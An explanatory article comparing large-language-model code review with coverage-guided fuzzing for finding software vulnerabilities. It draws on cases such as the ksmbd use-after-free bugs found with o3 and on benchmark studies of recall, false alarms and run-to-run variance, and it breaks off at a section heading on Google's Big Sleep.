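# Finding software vulnerabilities by language-model code review and by fuzzing: detection, cost and failure modes

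## How the two approaches look for vulnerabilities

A software vulnerability is a defect that an attacker could use to break a security property of a program, for example by reading another customer's records or taking over the machine the program runs on. Programmers have always looked for such defects by reading source code. Since the early 1990s they have also used fuzzing, which means running a program on very large numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. A newer method is to give source code as text to a large language model, which reports what looks wrong. The Internet Security Research Group, the non-profit behind the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, states in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) that models became essential to vulnerability research in early 2026.

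The distinction between reading a program and running it is more useful than the one between AI and fuzzing. A fuzzer runs the program and never interprets its source, whereas a model given only source code can only read it. Most of the successes reported since 2024 come from set-ups in which a model does both, so they are weak evidence of what a model can do by reading alone.

### Memory errors and broken rules

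A memory-safety bug lets a program read or write memory it should not. Suppose a registration form sets aside 100 bytes for a surname and somebody submits 8,000 characters. If the code copies them all without checking the length, the excess overwrites whatever the program stores next to the name, and an attacker who chooses those characters carefully may control what happens next. Such bugs are common in C and C++ because these languages leave the length check to the programmer. A tester who imitates normal customers would never submit such a long name, and the University of Virginia lecture slides *greybox fuzzing / static analysis / taint tracking* use one as an example of how "unrealistic" the inputs that trigger security bugs tend to be.

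A logic bug is a defect in which a program breaks its own intended rules, without necessarily crashing. For example, an online shop's vouchers may be meant to work only once, but the software doesn't mark a voucher as spent when the customer pays in two instalments. The customer gets the discount twice, while the program keeps running with no memory error. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines these bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules governing how software should work. They are difficult to detect because nobody has written down rules like the voucher one in a form that a machine could check. Drescher (2026) points out in *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* that logic bugs are also taking up a larger share of researchers' attention, because newer languages such as Rust prevent most memory errors.

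### The fuzzing loop

A software library is a collection of functions with no obvious place to input random bytes, so someone has to write a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the code under test. For example, a harness might pass them to an image decoder as if they were a picture. The harness determines which parts of the software the fuzzer can reach. CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) describes this work as the main drawback of fuzzing and says it takes many hours before each run.

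The fuzzer also needs starting inputs, or seeds, such as a few small valid pictures for an image decoder. It then runs a loop. *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, by Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, describes this loop using American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which popularized the technique after its release in 2013. AFL picks a seed and makes many slightly altered copies of it by flipping bits, adding small numbers, substituting boundary values, and deleting or inserting blocks. It runs the program on each copy. If the program crashes, AFL saves the input as a finding. If the program does something new, AFL adds the input to the seeds to alter further in later rounds, and it discards the remaining copies.

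Before the campaign starts, a special compiler inserts a few instructions at every branch of the program. These record each jump from one block of code to the next and roughly how often it happened. The fuzzer counts an input as doing "something new", and keeps it, if it causes a jump that no earlier input caused or moves the count for a jump into a new range. Going through a loop twice where earlier inputs went through once is enough, but going through it 102 times instead of 101 is not. Coverage, the share of the code or its branches that a set of inputs has executed, is thus the fuzzer's only guide. Researchers call the method grey-box because it uses this limited trace of the program's structure and no deeper analysis.

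Fuzzing also needs an oracle, which is a way to tell that a run went wrong. The simplest oracle is a crash, but it is a poor one for memory errors because a write two bytes past the end of a buffer may land in unused space and do no visible harm in that run. So fuzzing teams normally compile the program with a sanitizer, which adds instrumentation that reports certain kinds of error when they happen. AddressSanitizer, the best-known sanitizer, checks memory accesses and stops the program at the first invalid one.

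No sanitizer can do this for logic bugs in general, because the rule being broken is specific to each program. A developer can write a particular rule into the code as an assertion, a check that stops the program when the rule is broken, but each new rule takes separate work. Drescher's talk is about building oracles of this kind for one family of logic bugs, those that bypass the barrier a browser puts between websites.

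### The four-byte check

Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury illustrate the value of coverage feedback with a toy function that reads four characters and crashes only if they spell "bad!". It checks the characters in order, moving to the next only if the current one matches.

A fuzzer without feedback has to hit all four at once. Each character is a byte with 256 possible values, so there are

$$256^4 = 2^{32} \approx 4.3 \text{ billion}$$

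combinations, and at 10,000 runs a second the expected wait is about five days. With feedback the problem falls apart into four small ones. The first input that starts with "b" opens a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it and builds on it. If the fuzzer varied the right byte each time, each step would take about 256 tries and the whole search about 4 × 256 = 1,024, or a tenth of a second.

That figure is slightly optimistic, because a fuzzer has no information about which byte to change. If it picks one of the four positions at random, each try has a 1/4 × 1/256, or one in 1,024, chance of progress, and the four steps together take about 4,000 tries. This still assumes that the fuzzer always works on its most advanced seed, an assumption Böhme (2023) drops in a talk on the costs of fuzzing. If the fuzzer is equally likely to choose any seed it has saved, each step takes longer as the collection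 grows. The four steps then take about 1,024, 2,048, 3,072 and 4,096 tries, or roughly 10,000 in total, which still takes only about a second.

Actual runs follow this arithmetic only loosely. The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing*, an interactive textbook, tests the same toy function with 30,000 inputs generated from the seed "good". Without feedback, the fuzzer matched only the first character. With feedback, it matched three of the four characters but had still not produced the crash in the run shown. Its mutator makes several random edits to each input, so it often spoils a correct character while searching for the next.

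The example also depends on the program checking one character at a time. SWEN90006's *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, a chapter of university course notes, rewrites the function to compare all four bytes in a single operation. The function then has only two paths, so an input with three correct bytes takes the same path as one with none, and the fuzzer has to guess all four blindly. *Learning Inputs in Greybox Fuzzing* (2018) reports a similar problem with a real fuzzer, AFL. In twelve hours, AFL tried some 311 million inputs (about 7,200 a second) on a small function with five paths and never reached the one that required a 32-bit number to equal 42.

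According to *ROSA* (2025), newer fuzzers automatically split a multi-byte comparison into single-byte ones, or trace which input bytes feed into it, so a four-byte constant is no longer the obstacle it was in 2018. Feedback still helps only when partial success produces new coverage; otherwise the fuzzer has to guess.

When Böhme and colleagues ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a standard Unix developer's tool, about 30% of the paths were followed by only one input each, while a tenth were followed by between 1,000 and 100,000 each. Most random edits make a file invalid, and the program rejects invalid files in the same few places. More machines find the same bugs faster, but Böhme's data show that finding new bugs at a steady rate takes an exponentially growing number of machines. After a while, a tester who doubles the budget finds only a small, fixed number of additional bugs.

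### Reading without running

Single-pass review is the simplest way to use a language model on code. A person or a script puts source code into the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, and asks it to find vulnerabilities. Software splits the code into tokens, which are short fragments such as a keyword, part of a variable name or a bracket, and the model then produces its answer one token at a time. The answer is usually either a short bug report, which names a suspect function and describes what could go wrong there, or a statement that the code looks safe. Single-pass review does not compile or run the code.

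At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same file can therefore diverge early and reach different verdicts, with one run describing a bug in a function that the other passes as harmless. Because of this variation, a claim that the model found a bug is incomplete without the number of runs. Benchmark studies have measured how often verdicts differ between runs.

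The size of the context window also limits how much code a model can read at once. Nongpoh (2026) puts the Linux kernel at 36.9 million lines of C. At roughly ten tokens a line, that is about 370 million tokens, several hundred times the capacity of a million-token window. Someone therefore has to choose which files the model reads, and if that person already knows the bug, the choice reveals part of the answer. The model also cannot find a bug that depends on two distant files when only one of them is in the window.

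CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes early studies in which language models reviewed code using prompts and retrieved examples of known flaws, without external tools or running the code. The models reported flaws that did not exist and had trouble following complex control flow, the order in which a program's branches and calls happen. CSET says later models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering, are significantly better at reasoning about code.

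### Agents and combined systems

In agentic review, a model works in a loop, reading code, choosing what to read next, and running the program to check suspected bugs. It might open a file, search for every caller of a function, write a test input, run the program on it, and revise its hypothesis based on the sanitizer's output. If it succeeds, it produces a proof of concept, an input that demonstrates the bug on the running program. Google's agentic bug finder, Big Sleep, does this for V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. According to *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), it reviews newly added code once a day and writes a test case for each suspected bug. The test cases go to ClusterFuzz, which also handles crashes from Google's JavaScript fuzzer, Fuzzilli, so both systems have to produce an input that fails when run.

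A tool can be called "agentic" without running the code it reviews. In *AgenticVulHunter* (2026), a model starts from a changed line of code and explores related files in the repository before writing a review comment. *AgenticVulHunter* compares this approach with a "static LLM" baseline that lacks the exploration. Choosing which files to read eases the context window limit, but testing whether a suspected failure can happen requires running the code.

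Combined systems pair a model with a fuzzer, and they differ in which of the two does the searching. In one design, the fuzzer searches, and the model can help by writing harnesses or proposing seeds in a format that the program will accept. *Revelio* (2026) places in this group several entrants to the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build automatic bug finders run by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) cites KernelGPT, in which a model writes the system call descriptions that an existing kernel fuzzer needs. In the other design, the model searches the code and the fuzzer tests what it flags. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) has model agents mark suspicious points in the code, then directs coverage-guided fuzzing at those points. When run on 19 open-source projects that were already in OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service, the system found 41 previously unknown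 vulnerabilities, of which maintainers had confirmed 26.

Team Atlanta, the group that won DARPA's final, built Gondar, a system that adds language-model agents to Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java programs. The team's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* separates reaching the dangerous line of code from triggering the vulnerability there. Removing the exploration agent reduced the number of vulnerabilities reached from 42 to 29, and removing the exploitation agent reduced the number triggered from 37 to 18. Covering a line is therefore often not enough to detect the bug on it, and a model can help with either step. Gondar triggered 35 of the 46 vulnerabilities that Jazzer alone missed. These gains come from a model and a fuzzer together, so they would be poor evidence for a claim about single-pass review.

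### Real executions and reconstructed ones

A paper from June 2026 puts the difference between running and reading in a compact form. Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *CODE-AUGUR*, write $P$ for a program, $I$ for the inputs that an attacker can supply, and $\Pi_P(I)$ for the executions that the program really goes through on those inputs. $ERR$ is the set of executions that reach an error state. The program's real bugs are then

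$$\Pi_P(I) \cap ERR,$$

the executions that can happen and that go wrong.

A fuzzer samples the program's behaviour, $\Pi_P(I)$, directly. It picks inputs, runs the program, and reports the runs in which its oracle detects an error, so every reported error occurred in an actual run. A model lacks this direct access and works from its own reconstruction of what the program would do, which Luo and colleagues write as $\hat{\Pi}_P(I)$. The reconstruction may be excellent, but it isn't guaranteed to match the program's actual behaviour. No general procedure could guarantee a match either. CSET cites Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide non-trivial questions about the behaviour of arbitrary programs.

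Single-pass review can make two kinds of error. The model raises a false alarm when its reconstruction of the program contains a failing execution that never occurs in the real one. It misses a bug, and may report that the code is secure, when the reconstruction lacks a failing execution that the real program has.

An agent that can run the program replaces its reconstruction $\hat{\Pi}_P$ with a real execution $\Pi_P(i^*)$ for each suspicious input $i^*$, but still relies on the reconstruction for every input it never suspected. Luo and colleagues argue mainly that execution checks the inputs the agent suspects and leaves unchecked those it treats as safe. They acknowledge that the agent's reconstruction improves as it observes test runs, but those runs happen where the agent already has doubts.

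Their example comes from Little CMS, a colour-management library in which the organisers of DARPA's competition had planted a bug. The library keeps two descriptions of a pixel, which must have the same number of colour channels. A guard function checks that their colour models match, which normally means the channel counts match too. A language model reading this code follows the normal case and judges the code secure. But the guard also accepts a wildcard without comparing anything, which can leave the program with two different channel counts. These are stored as ordinary integers and cause no error until a loop, in a separate phase of the program and another source file, uses the larger count and reads past the end of a four-byte buffer.

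A fuzzer has trouble with the same bug for different reasons. It would need to generate a colour profile that has the wrong number of channels, yet is valid enough to pass the early checks and also survives until the later phase. When the two counts diverge, no sanitizer reports an error. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, a commentary on the paper, emphasises that the divergence produces no new coverage either, so the fuzzer has no signal to keep the input and build on it. In response, Luo and colleagues built Code-Augur, which has the model write the assumption behind each "secure" verdict into the source as an assertion. A fuzzer then tries to break that assertion.

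### Where each approach should fail

The notation gives predictions that we can test against real cases. A fuzzer misses a bug if it never samples an execution that triggers it. This happens when no harness leads to that execution, or when the conditions along the way give no sign of partial success. A fuzzer can also sample such an execution and still miss the bug, because the error is silent and the oracle doesn't detect it. Bugs that survive years of fuzzing should therefore cluster in unreached code, behind several conditions that must hold at once, and among logic errors.

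GStreamer, a framework that many Linux desktops use to play media files, had been continuously fuzzed for seven years when a researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* begins its explanation with the public statistics, which showed two active fuzzers covering only around 19% of the code. Higher coverage would not guarantee that fuzzing finds every vulnerability, because a line can run many times without receiving a value that makes it fail.

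Fuzzers should raise few false alarms, but they do raise some. A harness may call an internal function with arguments that no attacker could supply, and a crash it causes this way doesn't show a vulnerability. Luo and colleagues therefore accept a proof of concept only if it enters through the program's outer boundary. Fuzzers also report the same bug several times when it causes crashes in slightly different places. Fuzzing too, then, requires triage, which is the work of sorting reports into real, duplicate, unimportant and false.

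Language-model code review produces false alarms. According to the Internet Security Research Group, an open-source project receiving model-written reports in 2025 could expect most of them to be worthless, whereas a report in 2026 probably has a real bug behind it, though the stated severity or exploitability is often wrong. Raw output still needs sifting. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a vendor's test in which three models produced 446 findings, but only 121 potential issues remained after duplicates, false alarms and other non-issues were removed. Running the code should remove most false alarms, because they fail when someone tries to reproduce them.

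Running the code should help much less with missed bugs, because an agent that misreads a guard, as in Little CMS, never writes the test that would expose its mistake. Luo and colleagues doubt that asking a model to check the verdict would help, because the checker tends to overlook the same corner cases. But a model reading the source should do well at some problems that defeat a fuzzer. A constant in a comparison is visible in the source, whatever its length, and a model can infer from names and comments what the voucher rule was supposed to be. If the two methods fail for such different reasons, their findings on the same software should overlap only in part. Groß reached this conclusion for V8 and recommends that vendors use both.

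The hardest prediction to test is that code has no bugs. Böhme quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, which holds for a fuzzing campaign of any length. Still, a campaign that finds nothing records its coverage and the number of inputs it tried. Statisticians can use these to estimate the chance that one more input would expose a bug, but a language model's statement that a file looks safe comes with no such figures.

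## Code in the prompt and no execution: the ksmbd bug and benchmark studies

The best-known test of reading alone dates from May 2025. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Sean Heelan describes giving OpenAI's o3 model source code from ksmbd, a file server in the Linux kernel that implements the network file-sharing protocol SMB. He used no agent framework or tools, so o3 could not open other files or run anything. Ksmbd is off by default, but if an administrator turns it on, an attacker can reach it from another machine. Because it runs inside the kernel, a successful attack may give control of the whole computer.

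### A known bug as the yardstick

Heelan, a vulnerability researcher, had already found several bugs by auditing ksmbd by hand when OpenAI released o3. He tested whether the model could also find one of them, CVE-2025-37778. This bug is a use-after-free, in which a program frees memory and then keeps using it, even though other data may now be stored there.

The bug is in the code for logging in with Kerberos, a network authentication system. If the session is already valid, ksmbd releases its record of the user. This is safe only if the next function stores a new record or nothing uses the old one again, and neither is guaranteed. A reviewer has to work out how the session can be valid at that point, notice the paths that store no new record, and find the code that later uses the old one. Heelan thinks this is neither trivial nor "insanely complicated", and that he could walk a colleague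 through it in ten minutes.

He chose the code for the prompt by a rule that a tool could apply automatically. He took the function that handles login requests, the functions it calls down to three levels, and the code that receives requests and closes connections. This came to about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens. He told o3 to look for use-after-free bugs, explained what ksmbd does and what threats it faces, and urged the model to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. He had not tested whether these instructions helped.

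The set-up gave the model part of the answer. Heelan included function calls three levels deep because finding this bug requires that depth, and he knew which kind of bug to ask for. Someone without that knowledge would have to repeat the search for every type of request and every kind of bug.

o3 found the bug in 8 of 100 runs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 of 100, and the older Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan counts 66 o3 runs that reported no bug and 28 false alarms. With the eight hits that makes 102, so either one figure is slightly off or a couple of runs count twice. He reads the result as a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but the numbers are too small to establish that. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of this size about one time in five.

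He then ran o3 another 100 times on the code for all request types together, about 12,000 lines or 100,000 tokens. It found the Kerberos bug once. The relevant code was still in the prompt, so the extra code around it probably caused the drop. Chance is less plausible, since it would produce a fall from eight to one only about one time in 25.

Heelan gives no cost in dollars. The smaller experiment used about 2.7 million input tokens and the larger one about 10 million, and OpenAI also charges for the text the model generates. Pike notes in *Spending Too Much Money on a Coding Agent* that OpenAI cut o3's price by 80% on 10 June 2025, so the same runs would have cost a fifth as much a few weeks later.

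### The bug Heelan did not know about

While reading the output of the larger experiment, Heelan found a report of a bug that was new to him. The bug, CVE-2025-37899, is another use-after-free in ksmbd, in the code for logging off, and involves the same user record.

SMB allows two connections to share one session. When a client logs off on one connection, ksmbd waits for that connection's requests to finish and then releases the user record. It doesn't wait for the other connection, where a second thread, running at the same time, may still be using the record. Ksmbd counts the requests using the session but not those using the user record. The bug appears only when the logoff overlaps with a request on the other connection.

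Heelan also learned from the report that his own fix for the Kerberos bug was inadequate. He had proposed clearing the pointer to the user record immediately after freeing the record. The log-off code already did that and was still vulnerable, because another thread can use the record between the two steps. Rereading o3's reports from the first experiment, he found that some contained the same mistake and others explained why the fix would fail.

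The model discovered a real bug just by reading code, but an expert did much of the other work. Heelan chose the code, named the type of bug, and recognized the one good report among many bad ones, at a signal-to-noise ratio he puts at about 1:50. A commenter on his post points out that the new bug closely resembles the one he was using as a test. The case is therefore better evidence that a model can find a bug similar to a known one than that it can search unfamiliar code for bugs of any kind.

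### Timing bugs and the ksmbd fuzzing campaigns

To trigger the log-off bug, a fuzzer would have to send the right requests on two connections, and the requests would have to collide at the right moment. Coverage feedback gives little help with the timing, because earlier inputs have probably already executed both the line that frees the record and the lines that use it, and coverage is much the same whether those lines run a second apart or at the same instant. The kernel's version of AddressSanitizer would report the error, but only in a run where the collision happens.

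Suppose a suitable sequence of requests collides once in 100,000 attempts. A fuzzer that ran 25 test programs a second and kept repeating this one sequence would wait 4,000 seconds on average, or a little over an hour. That would be acceptable, but nothing in the fuzzer's feedback marks the sequence as worth repeating.

Ksmbd also hands each request to a background worker, which makes coverage harder to collect. A proposed kernel change, *[PATCH] ksmbd*, ties the coverage record to the connection so that recording continues when a worker processes the request.

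Fuzzers can still find timing bugs in this code. The security company Doyensec fuzzed ksmbd for a long time with syzkaller, Google's kernel fuzzer. Doyensec's *ksmbd vulnerability research* (2025) describes a use-after-free in which one thread removes an expired session from a table while another thread is clearing the same table. Syzkaller triggered this bug and one other but failed to generate an input that reproduced either crash, so the researchers had to work out the causes from the crash reports.

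The follow-up, Doyensec's *ksmbd* (2025), lists 23 bugs from the whole project, eight labelled as use-after-free. At least one of the 23 came from manual testing. The team rewrote the published SMB specification by hand as a grammar for the fuzzer, turned on optional features, and altered ksmbd to bypass password authentication. They ran 20 to 30 test programs a second on 20 virtual machines. After several weeks the fuzzer stopped reaching new code. When the team added recorded network traffic as seeds, the fuzzer immediately triggered another use-after-free.

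The campaign eventually covered around 60% of ksmbd, and 70% of the file that handles most requests. Doyensec measured coverage by function and acknowledges that this doesn't capture the order of operations, which is critical in a protocol like SMB. The team also tried a sanitizer meant to detect threads using the same data without coordination, but it produced many false alarms and reports about unrelated parts of the kernel.

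Neither of Heelan's bugs is on Doyensec's list. The fuzzer never ran the code containing the Kerberos bug because Doyensec judged valid Kerberos logins impractical for fuzzing and left them out. The log-off bug is in the file with 70% coverage, and Doyensec had enabled the option for several connections per session. The fuzzer more likely missed this bug because it never produced the right overlap between connections.

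This comparison is weak evidence that the two methods find different bugs. Heelan asked o3 for one kind of bug in one part of ksmbd, and some of Doyensec's bugs may no longer have been present in the version he used. Fuzzing also has not yet found all the bugs in the session code, where both of Heelan's bugs were. In a report to the Linux-CIFS mailing list, another team describes seven memory leaks that its own network fuzzer found there. An attacker could use them to exhaust the server's memory.

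### What repetition buys

A model that finds a bug in 8% of runs may still be useful if runs are cheap. If each run finds the bug with probability $p$, it misses with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent runs all miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one run finds the bug is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.08$, as in Heelan's smaller experiment, the chance of finding the bug at least once in ten runs is $1 - 0.92^{10}$, or about 57%. With $p = 0.01$, as in the larger one, the chance in a hundred runs is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Reaching 95% takes 36 runs in the first case and 299 in the second.

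False alarms accumulate differently. Heelan's smaller experiment produced about 0.28 per run. At that rate, the figures are:

| Runs | Chance of at least one correct report | Expected false alarms |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8% | 0.3 |
| 10 | 57% | 2.8 |
| 36 | 95% | 10 |
| 100 | 99.98% | 28 |

With more runs, the chance of finding the bug levels off, but the number of false alarms keeps growing in proportion. Some will repeat the same mistake, which makes checking quicker. But a person looking for an unknown bug can't stop at the first correct report, because the reports don't show which one is correct. Heelan replies to his commenter that a method that is wrong 99% of the time is still useful if something else can verify its output, and he compares models to fuzzers in this respect. He had no such automatic check in this experiment.

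The formula also needs a reliable value for $p$, which a few hits don't provide. With eight hits in 100, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3.5% to 15%, so the 57% for ten runs could be anywhere from 30% to 81%. With one hit in 100, the 63% could be as low as 2.5% or as high as 99.6%.

A further assumption is that $p$ applies to the bug in question. If a model finds one bug in 16% of runs and never finds another, the average rate is 8%, but no number of runs will reveal the second bug. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports this kind of limit for a scanner that uses knowledge from past security fixes and has a model, GPT-5 mini, judge candidate locations. In ten identical scans, the second scan added 32 findings on average, the third added 18, and later scans added fewer. Any three scans together contained on average 76% of the findings from all ten. Repeating the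 scan recovered bugs that the model had judged wrongly in one run and correctly in another, but not bugs for which the scanner lacked the relevant knowledge or had never selected the code.

### The same bug with GPT-5 and static analysis

Another way to improve the odds is to ask a narrower question. Later in 2025 a researcher writing as noperator, in *slice*, went back to Heelan's Kerberos bug with OpenAI's newer GPT-5 models. Nothing in this experiment ran ksmbd, but this time GitHub's CodeQL selected the code for the models. CodeQL is a static analysis tool, which searches source code according to fixed rules without executing it.

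CodeQL's built-in rules did not find the bug. noperator wrote a much broader rule that looked for any place where ksmbd releases memory and any place that might later use it. The rule returned 1,722 candidates across all 26,400 lines. Limiting the search to three levels of calls reduced these to 217. GPT-5 mini then checked whether the use could follow the release, which left about nine, and GPT-5 examined those in depth. All ten runs reported the Kerberos bug, at an average cost of $3.35 a run. One run also reported a second suspected bug, which noperator had not yet reviewed.

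The rise from 8% to ten out of ten is large, even though ten successes are compatible with a true rate of about 70%. But noperator changed the model and the question at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. He also already knew the bug and kept adjusting the CodeQL rule until it caught the bug. The result suggests that a model current at the time could reliably confirm this bug once a static tool had pointed to the two relevant places.

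o3, GPT-5 and the Claude versions that Heelan tried are now old models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports tests by the security company Forescout, in which 55% of models failed basic vulnerability research tasks in 2025 and none failed in 2026. Passing basic tasks doesn't show how many bugs a model would miss in a large project, though. Measuring that requires studies with many known bugs.

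### Recall and false alarms in controlled studies

Such studies usually report recall, the share of known vulnerabilities that a method finds, and precision, the share of its reports that are correct.

*Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) describes the comparison closest to Heelan's method. A script put all of a project's source files into one prompt, and the model returned a list of problems without opening or running anything else. The test set was ten C# projects containing 63 vulnerabilities. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall and precision, GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3 scored between 0.75 and 0.80, while three static analysis tools scored between 0.26 and 0.55. The models did better mainly because they found more of the vulnerabilities. They also raised more false alarms, with DeepSeek V3 raising the largest share,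 and often pointed to the wrong line.

These projects are very different from a kernel module. Each has only 3,500 to 5,500 characters of code, with a vulnerability roughly every 700 characters, so a reviewer who calls almost everything suspicious will do well on them. The models are also obsolete, so the study is now mostly useful as a record of what single-pass review could do in 2025 under easy conditions.

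In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a harder test, made up of 265 known vulnerabilities in real C, C++ and Java projects. They compared four traditional static analysis tools, five specialized systems that combine models with static analysis, and two general coding agents. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Both could execute commands, so they were not strictly limited to reading code, although the commands that Li and colleagues describe were text searches.

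On the 110 C and C++ vulnerabilities, the two agents averaged 60% recall and 32% precision. They did best on memory leaks, where Claude Code found 80%. They did worst on use-after-free bugs like those in ksmbd, where Codex found 10 of 25, Claude Code found 9, and all the other tools found none. The specialized systems did surprisingly badly. RepoAudit, which has model agents trace paths through the code, found 2 of the 110 even with GPT-5.4. KNighter, which uses a model to write new rules for a static analyser, found none.

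The precision figure is probably somewhat too low. Li and colleagues counted a report as false if it concerned a file with a known vulnerability but didn't match that vulnerability, and a few of these reports may describe real bugs that nobody had noticed. They therefore also ran the tools on 24 current open-source projects and modules. Of the 6,442 warnings they examined, 5,896 (92%) were false alarms. Codex did most of the labelling, and people checked a sample.

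That total combines model-based and traditional tools, whose false-alarm rates vary widely. The best tool for C and C++ had a false-alarm share of 9%, and the best for Java had 32%. The most common error was misjudging the role of a particular piece of code, which caused 3,734 of the false alarms. Another 861 occurred because the tool did not follow the program far enough from one function into the next.

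Running costs also vary widely. The most expensive scan of a single project in this study cost $1,248 and used a specialized system running on the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) spent between 6 and 36 cents per scan on small JavaScript applications. Their most expensive Claude configuration had a lower F1 score than their cheapest.

### Long files and distant code

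The drop from eight hits to one when Heelan supplied more code is a single result with an old model. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) repeats the comparison with models available in April 2026. Semgrep sells a static analysis tool, so it has an interest in the outcome. The study used vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported finding with its Mythos model, including one in the network file server of the FreeBSD operating system. Five models each read the code eight times, without running it.

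When GPT-5.4 read the whole file, it named the right function and part of the fault in two of eight runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never gave the right function as its main finding, but mentioned it as a secondary one in seven runs. When Semgrep supplied only the faulty function, both models identified it and the same part of the fault in all eight runs. The two models showed a similar pattern on an OpenBSD bug. The shorter prompt is easier partly because it reveals the location, so the test doesn't separate the effect of length from that of a very strong hint. The results still suggest that the weakness Heelan saw was present a year later.

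Project size matters less for agents than one might expect. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) gave six models the source code of four plugins for WordPress, a system for running websites. The models worked as agents and were told to use only the source as evidence. Each model had one known vulnerability to find per plugin, with three attempts for each of five prompts.

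Claude Opus 4.6 found the known vulnerability in 63% of its attempts, and the other five models in 35% to 48%. The three commercial models, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, found the vulnerability in a 331,000-line plugin with every prompt, but all six models missed the one in a 17,000-line plugin in all 90 attempts. Prompts that named the type of vulnerability worked better than open-ended ones, which supports the suspicion that Heelan made o3's task easier by asking for use-after-free bugs. The models reported over 1,600 findings, but the researchers checked them only for the known vulnerabilities, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

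Agents that choose which code to read can miss bugs because they don't find the relevant parts. Li and colleagues found that the vulnerabilities their agents missed tended to be in larger files. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, a function failed to release memory it had obtained through a project-specific routine. Both agents searched the file for routines that allocate memory but missed this one. When the researchers supplied a complete list of the relevant routines, recall on memory leaks rose from 68% to 90% for Codex and from 80% to 96% for Claude Code. So most of the missed leaks were search failures, and the models could recognize them once they knew which calls to examine.

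Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, examine how much language models gain from moving between files. Their task was to recognize false alarms from static analysis tools, which is easier than finding new bugs. On alerts from C and C++ projects, Claude Sonnet 4 recognized 36% of the false alarms when given the code in a single prompt, and 96% as an agent that could explore the project. Xiong and Zhang attribute the gain mainly to following code across files and working in several steps, and found that putting more code in the prompt helped much less. The benefit depended on the model, and on another set of alerts DeepSeek's model did better without the agent framework. Some configurations also dismissed real vulnerabilities as false alarms.

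Language models can miss flaws even in a small application if it repeats the same mistake. The largest program in Tal and colleagues' test has 381 lines in three files, yet the best Claude configuration scored an F1 of only 0.40 on it. Over five runs, that configuration missed every instance of one type of flaw, which lets a user influence which file the server reads or deletes. Across the benchmark, models tended to report only one example of a repeated problem, so a developer who fixes only what is reported will leave the application vulnerable.

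### Agreement between runs

A model can give different answers about the same code because it looks in different places or because it judges the same place differently. In *The History Is the Detector*, the scanner sends the same candidate locations to the model in every run. Some findings still appeared in only some runs, and in 98% of the absences the model had examined the location and dismissed it as a false alarm. Verdicts can also change when someone renames a variable or rewrites a comment, even though the program behaves the same.

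How often repeated runs give different results depends heavily on the model. *Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation of LLMs and SAST tools for CWE Prediction* (2026) gave small open models the same Python code three times, and the share of cases with three identical answers ranged from 8% to 82%. Neef and colleagues tested larger models. For a given plugin and prompt, all three attempts gave the same result 95% of the time for Gemini 3.1, 75% for Claude Opus 4.6 and only 50% for the two Qwen models. Consistency doesn't prove quality, since Gemini was the most consistent model but also missed the most vulnerabilities in all three attempts, while Claude varied more but found more.

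Tal and colleagues tested whether correct reports are more stable than incorrect ones. They ran five Claude configurations five times each on ten applications, and the models could read the project files. The reference was a list of 44 findings from Snyk's own static analysis tool, so the study measures agreement with that tool more than accuracy. The models reported 158 findings that were on the list, counted separately for each configuration, and 85% of these appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 findings that were not on the list, half appeared in only one run and 14% in all five.

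This suggests a simple filter in which the review is run several times and only recurring findings are kept. It would remove a lot of noise, but it would also have discarded Heelan's Kerberos bug, which o3 reported in 8 of 100 runs, and the bug he discovered in the log-off code.

The filter also misses mistakes that a model makes every time. In two of Tal and colleagues' applications, all 25 model runs reported an SQL injection, a flaw that lets a user insert commands into a database query, but Snyk's tool had reported nothing. One of the findings was probably right, and Snyk treats it as a likely gap in its product. The other was wrong. The code looks vulnerable, but the supposed database function only writes the query to a log and returns an empty result. Sending a single malicious query to the running application would have shown that there was no database behind it.

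## Big Sleep against fuzzers: SQLite in 2024 and V8 in 2026

An agent that could run that application could easily have rejected the false SQL injection. Google's Big Sleep can run the programs it reviews, and Google has published two comparisons of it with fuzzers. The first, from late 2024, concerns a single bug in SQLite, a database engine that many other programs include. The second, from October 2026, covers six months of bug reports on V8 and is much better evidence.

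### A recent change as the starting point

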